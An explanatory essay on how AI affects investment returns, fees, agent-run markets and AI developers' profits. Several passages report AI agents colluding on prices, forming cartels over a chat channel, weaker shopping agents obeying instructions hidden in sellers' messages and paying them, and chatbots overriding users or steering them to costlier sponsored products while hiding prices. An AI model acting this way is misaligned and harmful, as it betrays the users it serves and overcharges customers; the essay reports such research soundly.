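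Funds at the 75th percentile of reliance on AI earned 2–4% a year more, after adjusting for risk, than funds at the 25th. This gap appeared only after the release of the model behind ChatGPT, and lasted until at least September 2024, when the data end. The gains went to large, old and active hedge funds, and were much bigger at companies that had hired AI specialists before ChatGPT came out. Small and young hedge funds gained little, and mutual funds and other managers showed no clear benefit.

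So a tool that anyone could use for a few dollars at first widened the gap between investors, but this seems not to have lasted. In 2022, shares that AI-reliant funds traded heavily had wider *bid-ask spreads*, the difference between the prices at which dealers buy and sell. Dealers widen the spread when they fear that a customer knows more than they do, which raises trading costs for every other customer. By 2024, when most hedge funds were using AI, Sheng and colleagues no longer found wider spreads in these shares.

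Hedge funds using older kinds of AI also lost their advantage. Chen, Sialm and Xu (2026), in *The Growth and Performance of Artificial Intelligence in Asset Management*, studied hedge funds described as using AI to predict prices and choose trades. NBER's *Artificial Intelligence and Hedge Fund Investing* (2026) reports that these funds beat other hedge funds by about 0.5% a month before 2017. Afterwards their lead was too small to distinguish from zero, even among the funds that adopted AI first.

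Being early therefore didn't protect a fund once others caught up. But competition may not be the only reason for the decline. Most AI-driven funds follow similar strategies, trading bonds, currencies and other easily traded assets around the world, and those markets may have become less favourable.

It is harder to tell whether managers or their investors kept the gains. Sheng and colleagues calculated returns from the shares that funds reported holding, so their 2–4% is before fees. If a manager takes 20% of profits and AI adds 3% to the fund's return in a profitable year, the manager gets 0.6% and the investors get 2.4%. Over many years the manager's portion would probably be larger, since managers share in gains but not in losses.

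Hedge fund databases usually record returns after fees, so investors in the early AI-driven funds probably received part of the extra 0.5% a month. But few people could benefit, because even in 2024 AI-driven funds managed only about $12 billion.

### Fees

None of these studies shows that AI has lowered what investors pay for management or advice. Fund fees were falling long before ChatGPT. Lauren Cohen told Bloomberg, in an article republished by Advisor Perspectives, that it is "very hard to justify active-management fees" for decisions an algorithm can anticipate, but this is an argument about what fees should be.

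Index funds are already a cheap replacement for predictable managers, so investors don't need AI for that. AI is more likely to affect the fees of managers whose trades are hard to predict, and those fees could rise. Cohen and colleagues found that funds with higher management fees were already slightly less predictable. Reuter cites data showing that managers who ran only active funds earned an average of $751,000 a year, compared with $272,000 for those who ran only index funds. It is not yet known whether the least predictable active managers earn the most, and Reuter called finding out a crucial next step.

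Advice might be easier to replace than stock-picking, although a cheap model may not provide the reassurance that many clients want from an adviser.

### When everyone uses the same model

Investors who use the same model on the same data should compete away their profits quickly, like the identically informed traders in Holden and Subrahmanyam's model. *AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (2026) adds that these investors may then spend more on data and computing to get ahead again, which makes the next advantage disappear faster.

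Using different models may not help. *Penalize the Common Trade* (2026) points out that two funds can build completely different systems and still make the same trades, because both learn from similar prices and company reports. In Wang's simulations, for example, five of the six models traded regularly, and all five favoured the shares with the most positive news scores. Those scores had almost no relationship to returns over the following week, so the models were crowding into trades that weren't profitable.

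Real AI-driven hedge funds seem to be more varied. Chen and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.02 between their returns, compared with 0.12 for other hedge funds. The paper's August 2025 draft reported the opposite, so the result may depend on the definition of an AI fund or the choice of comparison group. Most of these funds also predate ChatGPT and built their own systems, so they are a poor guide to what would happen if thousands of investors rented the same system.

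An experiment in early 2026 came closer to that situation. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 accounts that traded users' real money in a small cryptocurrency market for 21 days, all using the same Qwen model. The accounts still differed, because each user chose their own settings and wrote their own instructions.

Instructions can change what a model does. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets, it cut the share of its portfolio in stocks by about 30 percentage points. This reduced its largest losses but didn't improve its choice of stocks. Wang concludes that people who build trading agents should supply the advantage themselves, from their own data or signals. The hedge funds that gained most from ChatGPT seem to have done something similar, by combining a public tool with specialists and resources that their rivals lacked.

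## Experiments with AI agents that trade, set prices and bargain

Having many AI agents lowers rents only if the agents compete, and researchers have started to use simulated markets to test whether they do. In the trading and pricing experiments, each agent works for a different owner or firm and serves it well. Other investors or customers pay the rent, so it resembles a monopoly rent more than an agency rent. The results still matter to people who hire agents, because AI systems could also set the fees that rival managers charge.

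### Trading

Suppose two traders know that a share priced at $100 is worth $110, and that every 100 shares they buy raise the price by $1. If they compete, each buys about 333 shares, the price rises to about $106.67, and each makes about $1,111. If each bought only 250, the price would stop at $105 and each would make $1,250. But either could then make $1,406 by buying 375, which would leave the other with about $938. Buying only 250 is therefore more profitable than competing only if something keeps the other trader from buying more.

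*AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025) studies a problem like this using simple AI traders in an extended version of Kyle's model. The traders used Q-learning, a basic kind of *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error. Each program kept a table of estimated earnings for each possible trade in each situation. It began by trading mostly at random, updated the table after every trade, and gradually settled on the trades that had earned the most. Each period, the programs traded a new asset whose value they were all given. They couldn't communicate and had no instructions to cooperate.

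In a market with little noise trading, two trading programs learned to hold back and made about 10% more than they would have made by competing. A perfect cartel would have made about 13% more than under competition, so the programs captured roughly three-quarters of the possible gain from collusion.

They sustained this by punishing each other. Each program could see the previous period's price and the value of the asset. Both traded cautiously as long as the price had moved only moderately towards the value. If it had moved too far, usually because somebody had traded too much, both traded aggressively for about two periods and lost profit. When Dou and colleagues forced one program to trade more, the other responded with the same aggressive trading. When they hid the previous price from the programs, the extra profit disappeared.

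Punishment works only if the price shows what the informed traders did, which requires little noise trading and many investors who respond to the price but not to news about the asset's value. Without enough of these investors, market makers focus on working out what the informed traders know, the informed traders trade cautiously to hide it, and the price reveals too little about their trades.

Where these conditions failed, the programs still made more than competing traders would, but because they had learned badly, which Dou and colleagues call "artificial stupidity". Suppose a program buys heavily just as noise traders happen to buy too. The price jumps, the program takes a large loss, and it lowers its estimate of the profit from heavy buying so far that it rarely tries it again. If noise traders happen to sell instead, the program makes a large profit and buys heavily again, and the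 later results bring its estimate back down. It therefore corrects its overestimates but not its underestimates. Large trades are the most exposed to bad luck, so all the programs end up avoiding them.

Competition should break the learning bias more easily than the punishment scheme. A biased program doesn't retaliate, so a rival with a better learning method could trade more and keep the extra profit.

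Unlike the traders in Holden and Subrahmanyam's model, these programs get new information every period, so a program that gives up some profit now can benefit later when its rival does the same.

When Dou and colleagues raised the number of trading programs from two to nine, the programs captured less of the possible gain from collusion and prices became more accurate. With little noise trading, the portion captured began to fall only at four programs. But a larger group also has more to gain from colluding. If each share bought moves the price by a fixed amount, nine competing traders together make only 36% of what a cartel would. Capturing a quarter of the difference would raise their profits by about 44%.

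The programs' owners collect this money from other investors. With little noise trading, all of it came from the investors who ignore news. With heavy noise trading, about a fifth came from noise traders. A passive owner could belong to either group, since an index fund has to buy a share that joins its index, whatever the share is worth.

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, the financial writer Aaron Brown (2025) objected to the word "collusion" because it means a secret agreement, and the programs had made no agreement. The distinction could matter in court, but the other investors lose the same amount either way. A more serious limitation is that the programs took between 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle down, in a market that never changed and that no new trader could enter. Real firms do train trading programs in simulated markets, so the number of periods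 alone doesn't rule the result out. Goldstein (2026) told a European Central Bank forum that data for studying real AI traders aren't readily available.

### Setting prices

Language models need far less practice. Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 rounds. Each agent saw both firms' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. Both agents were told to maximise long-run profit, and neither was told to collude. Prices still ended above the competitive level.

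The wording of the instructions made a large difference to prices and profits. One version told the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and many pairs of agents given this version earned nearly as much as a monopolist. Another version mentioned that undercutting a rival can increase sales, and these agents charged less. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer also replaced some agents' notes with text about avoiding a price war, and those agents then raised their prices.

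The result also depends on the model. Garra repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1 in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026). If the product costs $1 to make, competing firms in this market would charge about $1.47 and a monopolist about $1.93. When the instructions stressed profitability, 76% of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5% of runs ended above the monopoly price. When the instructions mentioned undercutting, the average price was slightly below the competitive level.

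In both experiments the firms sold somewhat different products, so a firm that charged more still kept some customers. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a more competitive market, where two firms sell the same product and the cheaper one gets every customer. In theory the price should fall almost to cost. Most ordinary learning programs reached that price, though some took millions of rounds.

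Language models that set prices left customers with little of the *surplus*, the total gain from trade, only in some deployments. Customers kept 15% of it when each model set a price every round after reading the full record of both firms' prices. They kept 95% when each model saw only a summary of its own results and updated its pricing policy every 25 or 50 rounds.

To find out why, Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in a market with differentiated products. It made no difference whether the model chose a single price or gave probabilities for several. Hiding the rival's price roughly halved the amount by which prices exceeded the competitive level, and so did replacing the full record with a summary. Models that saw everything often wrote about their rival in their notes, and sometimes rejected a profitable price cut because they expected the rival to cut its price in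 response. Models that saw only their own results wrote mostly about which prices had sold well.

Hiding prices had less effect when the competing agents were deployed differently. In one run, an agent that read the full record competed with one that worked from summaries, and both could see each other's prices. Within about 45 rounds they reached the highest price allowed, 0.36, whereas competition would have kept the price below 0.13. The agent with summaries sometimes charged slightly less and took all the customers for that round, so it earned 66% of the profit. In another run, the agent with summaries couldn't see its rival's price, but it learned from its own sales that high prices were still profitable. The average price fell to 0.26, twice the competitive level, and that agent earned 71% of the profit.

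Each of these mixed markets was run only once, so the exact figures are not reliable. The runs do show that an agent can exploit a rival's high price without bringing it down.

### Whether more sellers bring prices down

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the number of sellers, all using DeepSeek-R1. Two sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price, three charged 36% more, four 11% and five 3%. It took five identical agents to remove nearly all of the extra profit, and going from two to three raised prices.

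Bichler and colleagues found no such pattern in their single runs. Three agents that all read the full record ended at an average price of 0.26, and four such agents held the maximum price of 0.36 from round 74 on. When three sellers used a mix of deployments, the price fell to about the competitive level.

Differences between sellers often reduced the increase as much as adding sellers did. In Keppo and colleagues' experiments, the increase with two sellers shrank from 22% to 10% when one seller maximized only immediate profit, and to 7% when one had less data about its rival. Pairing a language model with a Q-learning program cut it to between 2% and 8%. But pairing large and small versions of the same language model left it at 21%, because the smaller one followed the larger one's lead. Customers might therefore gain little from having several sellers if they all use models from one developer.

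A single effective undercutter can also bring down a high price. Bichler and colleagues matched a language model against a program that could observe its rival's price and calculate what every possible price would have earned. The program priced just below the model and earned 71% of the profit. After about 200 rounds the model stopped charging a high price, and the price fell to about 0.19.

Garra tested the effect of an entrant by adding a third seller that chose its prices at random. This lowered prices more than either warning the agents not to collude or making them pay expected damages for overcharging. A seller that picks prices at random would probably not survive as a business, so this is better evidence about what a regulator could do than about what a market would do by itself. None of these experiments lets firms enter in response to high profits, which is how competition usually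 removes a monopoly rent.

Agents collude more when they can talk to each other. In *Emergent Price Fixing by LLM Auction Agents*, sellers had an optional chat channel and were told only to maximise profit. Models from every major developer used the channel to form cartels, and one agent proposed that they "set all asks at 63 next cycle".

Real markets have more complicated demand than these experiments, and customers who shop around. The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software around 2017, before language models. Stephanie Assad and colleagues found in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024) that where two or three stations competed, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. This fits the finding that a single different rival can keep prices down. These results are more worrying for markets with only a few sellers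 than for fund management, which has thousands of competitors.

### Bargaining

When two agents bargain, a better agent for one side can mean a worse deal for the other. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues (2025) had language models negotiate the prices of real products, such as cars and electronics, with one model representing the buyer and another the seller. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, note the "large disparities" between the deals the models obtained. Some agents also made mistakes that a person would notice, such as exceeding the buyer's budget.

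In *Project Deal* (2026), Anthropic's Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of its employees, using real money. In some rounds, Anthropic randomly assigned each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus sold items for about $2.70 more than Haiku and bought them for about $2.45 less, a gain of about 12–13% on an average price of about $20. People represented by Haiku thought their deals were about as fair as people represented by Opus thought theirs were.

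That last result counts against the idea that competition will discipline agents, because someone who can't tell that she is getting worse deals has no reason to switch to a better agent, however many are on offer.

The person with the better model gained, but its developer could charge for that advantage. Someone who trades goods worth $10,000 a year might pay up to about $1,200 a year for an agent that improves her prices by 12%. If everyone she deals with buys the same agent, the advantage cancels out, but anyone who stopped paying for it would get worse prices. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues observe in *The Coasean Singularity* that human agents can charge a lot in such contests partly because the best ones are scarce. Copying AI agents removes that scarcity only if rival developers offer models of similar quality.

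Owners might also compete by making their agents tougher bargainers. Suppose a buyer values a bicycle at $100 and the seller values it at $60, so any price in between would benefit both. If the buyer tells her agent never to pay more than $70, and the seller tells his never to accept less than $90, they make no deal and lose the $40 of surplus. Hadfield and Koh warn of this kind of race to the bottom, because people can choose an AI agent's preferences much more freely than a human agent's.

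### Buying in a marketplace

More sellers help a customer only if her agent considers their offers. Gagan Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft tested this in *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market with 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by language models. The customers' agents searched for restaurants or builders, asked for offers and paid. The best models got customers close to the maximum value available, but only when the search tool had already found the right businesses.

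All the models tended to accept the first reasonable offer. This made a fast reply 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer. Suppose a builder who charges $1,000 replies a second before one who charges $900. The customer pays $100 too much, and the cheaper builder learns to reply faster rather than cut his price. As in the races between high-frequency traders, adding rivals may then increase spending on speed without leaving the customer better off.

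Longer lists of search results didn't help either. Most models still contacted only a few businesses, and customers ended up with less value. Some models were also easy to manipulate, though Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every attempt. When businesses hid instructions to the customer's agent in their messages, a few of the weaker models sent all their payments to those businesses.

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Amine Allouah and colleagues had models choose products in a mock online shop and found other biases. Each model favoured products in certain positions on the page, though the positions differed between models. The models avoided products marked as sponsored but favoured those the shop itself endorsed, so a shop could sell endorsements instead of advertisements. A seller could also win more sales just by rewriting its product description. Millions of customers who use the same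 model will make the same mistakes. Hadfield and Koh point out that shared mistakes can distort prices, while independent ones tend to cancel out across many customers.

A new AI model doesn't always spread customers' choices more widely. *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics* (Kim, Salemi and colleagues, 2026) simulated ten users who picked among six models to answer factual questions and went back to those that had answered correctly. A seventh model arrived halfway through. Concentration, measured as the sum of the squares of the models' percentage shares (10,000 for a monopoly), rose from 1,941 to 2,430 when the new model was the most accurate one and from 3,177 to 3,789 when it was an average one. In the second case, concentration rose mainly because users kept moving to the model that was already ahead.

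That might have happened without the newcomer. The simulation also measures market share rather than rent. Users who move to a more accurate model are better off, but they might lose part of that gain if the leading developer could raise its price once they had settled on its model.

### Divided loyalty

So far the agents have mostly tried to serve whoever they represented. In *Of Models and Tin Men* (2023), Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson tested what happens when agents have other aims, giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a simple online shopping task in which the user's wishes conflicted with the model's own objectives. Both models sometimes overrode the user. GPT-3.5 adjusted its behaviour depending on how much the user could find out, as an agent in contract theory would, while GPT-4 stuck more rigidly to the values it learned in training.

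Addison Wu and colleagues, in *Ads in AI Chatbots?* (2026), tested what models recommend when the company that runs the chatbot earns money from sponsored products. Most models favoured the company over the user in at least some situations. In 83% of cases, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much as the alternative. GPT-5.1 interrupted purchases to show sponsored options 94% of the time, and Qwen 3 Next hid unfavourable prices in 24% of cases.

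If the alternative costs $500, a user who follows such a recommendation could pay over $400 too much, and the sponsor and the chatbot company share the difference. The user is the principal who loses, but the company is also a principal. A model that favours sponsors may be doing what the company wants, like the wealth manager's AI system in Kurz and colleagues' simulation.

People seem to follow such advice without noticing the bias. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), Francesco Salvi and colleagues had about 2,000 people choose a book using either a search engine or a language model. They secretly made a fifth of the books sponsored. When the model promoted those books, 61% of people chose one, compared with 22% of those who used a search engine that gave sponsored books better positions. Most people didn't realise that the model was steering them, and labelling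 the books as sponsored made no significant difference.

The models in Wu and colleagues' tests behaved very differently, so a user could in principle avoid much of this loss by switching. But a loyal agent wins few customers from people who don't know that their current agent is disloyal. Shahidi and colleagues expect strong demand for reliable information about how well agents perform, but say users will be right to worry about developers gaming the tests.

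## Prices and profits in the market for AI models

A developer can run a million copies of its AI model, but nobody else can run the model without its *weights*, the numbers set during training. Until a rival builds an equally good model, the developer can charge far more than its own model costs to run. Competition can come from another developer that keeps its weights secret or from an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download.

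### What a fixed level of ability costs

Epoch AI, a research group, measured how fast prices fall by tracking the cheapest model that reached a given test score. In March 2023, GPT-4 scored 33% on a set of PhD-level science questions and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By December 2024, a small model, Phi 4, scored 53% and cost $0.12. Epoch AI fitted a trend to such cases and found that the price of matching GPT-4's score fell by a factor of 40 a year. Across six tests and a range of scores, the yearly factor ranged from 9 to 900. The fastest declines came in the last year of the data, which end in early 2025, and may not have continued.

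Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, found a similar decline in prices on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to hundreds of models. A model as capable as the best of 2023 had become about 1,000 times cheaper. But the average price buyers paid per token stayed roughly constant because they moved to better models. According to the published version of the study, as quoted in the newsletter *LLMs werden radikal billiger*, the median score of the models in use rose from 0.30 to 0.44 during 2025.

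The best models have not become cheaper in the same way. Demirer and colleagues found that closed developers, which keep their weights secret, rarely cut a model's price and often launch its successor at the same one. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that prices in the cheapest tier of models halve about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices show no clear trend. (Du's decline is slower than Epoch AI's, probably because the models within a tier also improve.)

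The cost of an answer can rise even when the price per token stays constant, because many newer models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. At $10 per million tokens, a 1,000-token answer costs one cent, but 20,000 tokens of reasoning add another 20 cents. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the recent progress on difficult tests came from models that cost more to use.

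Models became cheaper to run, so falling prices don't show that rents fell. The price gap between open and closed models is more informative. Demirer and colleagues found that open models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same test scores. At least ten companies sold access to each of 14 open models, while most closed models had a single seller. If competition pushes the price of an open model down to its running cost, and a similar closed model costs as much to run, then about 90% of the closed model's price is markup.

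That is probably an overestimate, because closed models may cost more to run and buyers evidently saw differences that the tests did not show, since open models still handled less than 30% of the tokens. The discount is also smaller among the best models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed model.

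### How long a lead lasts

On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models on public sale. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding when a closed model first reached Kimi's score on an index of many tests. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until the next open release.

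This lag shows little sign of disappearing. By Raschka's method, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025. Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* extended a popular trend line to forecast when the gap would reach zero. On the forecast date, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days. Dborin had doubted the forecast because the average gap over 18 tests had stayed at just under five months.

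Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI finds that the lag in general ability has averaged 4 months since January 2026. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, Epoch AI, October 2026) finds a lag of 6–7 months in cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of 4–6 months on tests with public questions and 8–10 months on tests with secret ones. Developers can't prepare a model for questions they haven't seen, so the longer figure may be closer to what customers experience.

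Customers who choose Amazon's Ergo, an open-weight model released on December 1, 2026, give up some performance for a lower price. Ergo passed 65% of tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

Suppose Opus costs $10 a task and fails 15% of the time, while Ergo costs $1 and fails 35% of the time. If a failed task costs the customer $10, the average total is $4.50 with Ergo and $11.50 with Opus. If a failure costs $1,000, the average is $351 with Ergo and $160 with Opus. Opus is the better choice whenever a failure costs more than $45, and a customer who loses $1,000 per failure would still gain by choosing it at $200 a task. A customer who can check the work cheaply could try Ergo first and use Opus only for the failures, paying an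 average of $4.50 a task instead of $10.

A developer can therefore charge most where mistakes are expensive and hard to detect. *State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, found that closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic did much of the high-value work at high prices, while cheap open models did a large volume of less valuable work. It also found that even very large price differences moved only some of the demand.

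### What a short lead is worth

Most customers lose little by waiting three months for a cheaper AI model, but a trader who waits may lose nearly all the benefit, because other traders will already have corrected the mispricings that the better model would have found. In Holden and Subrahmanyam's model of informed trading, even a second trader with the same information removes almost all the profit, so most of the value of an AI trading model comes from the time when nobody else has it.

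Suppose sole ownership of the best model is worth $100 million a year in trading profits. A single 93-day lead is then worth about $25 million. But a developer that builds a better model every three months can collect the full $100 million every year, even though rivals match each model within 93 days. Its profits, like those of high-frequency traders, depend more on staying ahead than on how far ahead it is.

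Developers can also use models they haven't released. Raschka's lag starts when a closed model goes on sale, so if its developer had already used it for three months, the real lead over open models would be six months. The developer would also have had a three-month lead over its own customers.

An AI developer can learn valuable information from models it has not yet released. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a *Joint statement* that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Bitcoin's price fell sharply, Bloomingbit reported in *FT Says OpenAI, Anthropic AI Research Did Not Break RSA-2048* (2026). Anyone who knew of the weaknesses beforehand could have made money by selling Bitcoin short, and the people who bought from them could not have learned of the danger by testing any model on sale.

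### Revenue, losses and rent

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). In the third quarter, the company took in $10 billion and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It therefore spent about $2.09 for every dollar of revenue.

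Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $47 billion in May 2026. In 2025 Anthropic lost more than $8 billion from operations on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, but by September 2026 it reportedly expected a second consecutive quarter of adjusted operating profit.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, including the share those companies keep. Counting OpenAI's sales this way raised its reported revenue from about $50 billion to $70 billion, according to Axios's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). In 2025, 47% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces, and the marketplaces' fees took about 16% of those sales.

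A developer can have high revenue and a large markup without earning any rent. Suppose it spends $1 billion training a model that costs $1 to run per unit of work, and charges $10 per unit. If it sells 100 million units, the markup brings in $900 million, which is $100 million less than the training cost, so the developer earns no rent. Informed traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model likewise earn none when their trading profits only cover the cost of their research.

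If several developers spend $1 billion each to win the same customers, they use up the rent they are competing for. Part of it may go to chip makers, cloud companies and scarce researchers, who can charge more when developers bid against each other. OpenAI's losses are therefore consistent with customers paying a large markup.

Investors seem to expect AI companies to earn rents later. They valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. The funding rounds that Peterson lists since March 2025 add up to about $270 billion, less than a sixth of the combined value. Part of the difference compensates early investors for the risk that the companies would fail, but a company that only ever earned an ordinary return would probably not be worth so much more than investors had put in. Both companies were private, so most passive owners had no share in the gain.

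Peterson calculates how much the companies would have to sell to justify these prices. If investors require a 15% annual return and the companies eventually keep 25% of revenue as cash, their combined revenue must reach $2.79 trillion in the tenth year. If investors require only 10% and the companies keep 40%, $733 billion is enough. In the first case, about three-quarters of the companies' value comes from cash they would earn after the tenth year. Investors who pay these prices are therefore assuming an advantage that lasts for decades, even though any one model's lead lasts for months. Peterson notes that the companies may also earn money in other ways, such as royalties on new drugs or stakes in businesses that use AI.

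### Whether competition will last

Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to have less pricing power than human ones because they cost little to copy. The market leader has also changed often. Demirer and colleagues found that Anthropic, Google and xAI had each led the market during the year, and that none of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter in December 2025 had existed ten months earlier. Du's figures show the sum of squared market shares falling from 4,558, roughly the level of a market with two equal firms, to 2,086, roughly the level with five.

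Several developers' best models also remain close in performance. In October 2026, *The Epoch Brief* reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had tied Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on Epoch AI's index, just behind two models from Anthropic and OpenAI that shared first place (Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

Fixed costs could push prices down further. Anthropic has agreed to pay at least $518 billion for computing infrastructure over about a decade, and it owes about 80% of that whether or not it uses the capacity. If demand is lower than expected, it would gain by selling the spare capacity at almost any price above the extra cost of running it.

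The market may stay concentrated partly because of computing power. Running a downloaded open model still takes expensive computers, and training a competing model takes far more of them. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the US and about 10% to China. On OpenRouter, the number of developers of closed models stayed at ten from April to December 2025, even as companies offering open models multiplied.

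Users' data may add to the leaders' advantage. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could train their models directly on user feedback, which a company that only publishes weights doesn't receive. More customers would then lead to a better model, and the revenue from them would pay for the next one.

Customers may also find switching troublesome. In data from Microsoft's cloud service, Demirer and colleagues found that more than half of firms used only one model in a given month, and most of the others used one model for over 90% of their work. These firms seem more loyal than customers on OpenRouter, who change models often. OpenRouter makes switching unusually easy, so the best evidence of competition comes from an especially competitive part of the market.

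Open models could also stop appearing. Peterson warns that their developers may stop giving the weights away once their models are nearly as good as the best closed ones. Customers would then lose their cheapest alternative just as it became good enough to replace those closed models.

Prices may still differ between sellers even if agents are plentiful. Shahidi and colleagues point out that many economists expected the internet to remove such differences, but it largely failed to, partly because products differ and partly because sellers learned to make comparison harder. They also note that agents may perform better with more computing power. If so, people could pay a lot for an agent in an important negotiation, and much of that money would go to whoever owned the computers.

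### Payments the customer doesn't see

A developer can also earn money from people who want to influence its agents. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term *shadow principals* for developers, advertisers and others whose interests an agent serves without its user's knowledge. Shadow principals might influence how the developer trains the agent, plant favourable material in its training data, or control the information it looks up. Stocker and Lehr suggest that advertisers may move money from websites into AI development as agents increasingly read web pages in people's place.

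Suppose an investor with $1 million asks an AI adviser to choose between two funds that track the same index. One charges 0.05% a year and the other 0.25%, a difference of $2,000 a year. The expensive fund pays the adviser's developer $1,500 a year for the recommendation, so the developer can offer the adviser for free. An honest rival charges $200 a year and recommends the cheap fund. The investor would save $1,800 a year by choosing the honest adviser, but if she compares only the advisers' prices, she will choose the free one.

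More competition between advisers that accept such payments might not help the owner much. Each adviser could spend the $1,500 on extra features to attract users, until none earned a rent. She would receive features that may be worth less to her than $1,500, and would still overpay by $2,000 for the fund.

In this example, the cost at least appears in the fund's expense ratio. If the sponsor sold something with a negotiated price, such as a private investment or a house, the owner might have no public figure to compare the price with.

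Agents could also reduce what sellers gain from advertising. Shahidi and colleagues expect an agent that works for its user to ignore much of the persuasion that affects people. But some models have already favoured sponsored products in tests, and Shahidi and colleagues also warn that an agent supplied by a shopping site or other platform may steer users towards whatever benefits the platform.

If an owner ran an open-weight model on her own computer as her adviser, the developer couldn't change it after a sponsor had paid, but any bias from training would remain. Stocker and Lehr expect users with technical skill and money to protect themselves better than others can, and they call for better ways to measure whose interests agents serve. An owner without those skills could ask agents from several developers the same question, which might expose a sponsor who had paid one developer but not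 one who had paid them all.

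## What share of returns passive owners would keep

If an investment returns 5% a year before fees, a 0.10% fee takes 2% of that return and the owner keeps 98%. The table shows what owners keep with other agents, assuming every agent earns the same 5% before fees.

| What the owner pays for | Yearly cost | Retained share |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap index fund | 0.10% | 98% |
| Average US index equity fund at 0.05%, plus 0.24% lost in trading | 0.29% | 94% |
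| Average active US equity fund | 0.64% | 87% |
| Index fund at 0.10% and an adviser at 1% | 1.10% | 78% |
| Average active European equity fund | 1.32% | 74% |
| Hedge fund charging 2% and a fifth of the remaining profit | 2.60% | 48% |

The trading loss in the second row is Pedersen's estimate.

The last row may understate the share that hedge fund clients keep, because owners hire hedge funds in the hope of earning more than 5%. To leave its clients 4.9%, as the cheap index fund does, a hedge fund on these terms would have to earn about 8.1% before fees. But the row also assumes steady returns, which overstates the share clients keep, since managers share in gains but not in losses. An owner who splits her money equally between a hedge fund that gains 25% and one that loses 15% also earns 5% before fees, but she keeps only 0.7%, or 14% of the return.

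A fee also removes money that would have earned returns in later years. This is what $100,000 grows to over 40 years at 5%:

| Yearly fee | Final wealth | Compared with no fee |
|---|---|---|
| None | $704,000 | 100% |
| 0.1% | $678,000 | 96% |
| 1% | $480,000 | 68% |
| 2% | $326,000 | 46% |

If the manager charging 2% had no costs and invested every fee at 5%, the manager would end up with $378,000, more than the client.

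### If agents reinvest everything they take

The same thing could happen to owners as a group. Suppose they start with all the wealth, and agents take a fraction f of their returns. Owners and agents both reinvest everything they get, at the same rate of return. Total wealth then grows as fast as it would without fees, but owners' wealth grows only 1 − f times as fast. Each time total wealth doubles, owners' wealth is 2¹⁻ᶠ times what it was, so their share of the total shrinks by a factor of 2ᶠ. After n doublings,

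owners' share = 2⁻ᶠⁿ

The share reaches one half when n = 1/f.

| Fraction of returns agents take | Doublings until owners' share halves | Growth in total wealth by then | Time at 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 | about a quadrillion times | 710 years |
| 10% | 10 | about 1,000 times | 142 years |
| 50% | 2 | 4 times | 28 years |

A cheap index fund takes about 2% of returns, and the hedge fund in the first table takes about half. If agents took 10%, owners would be about 500 times richer by the time their share of total wealth had halved, so Hanson could be right that owners come out ahead, and Christiano could also be right that they lose influence.

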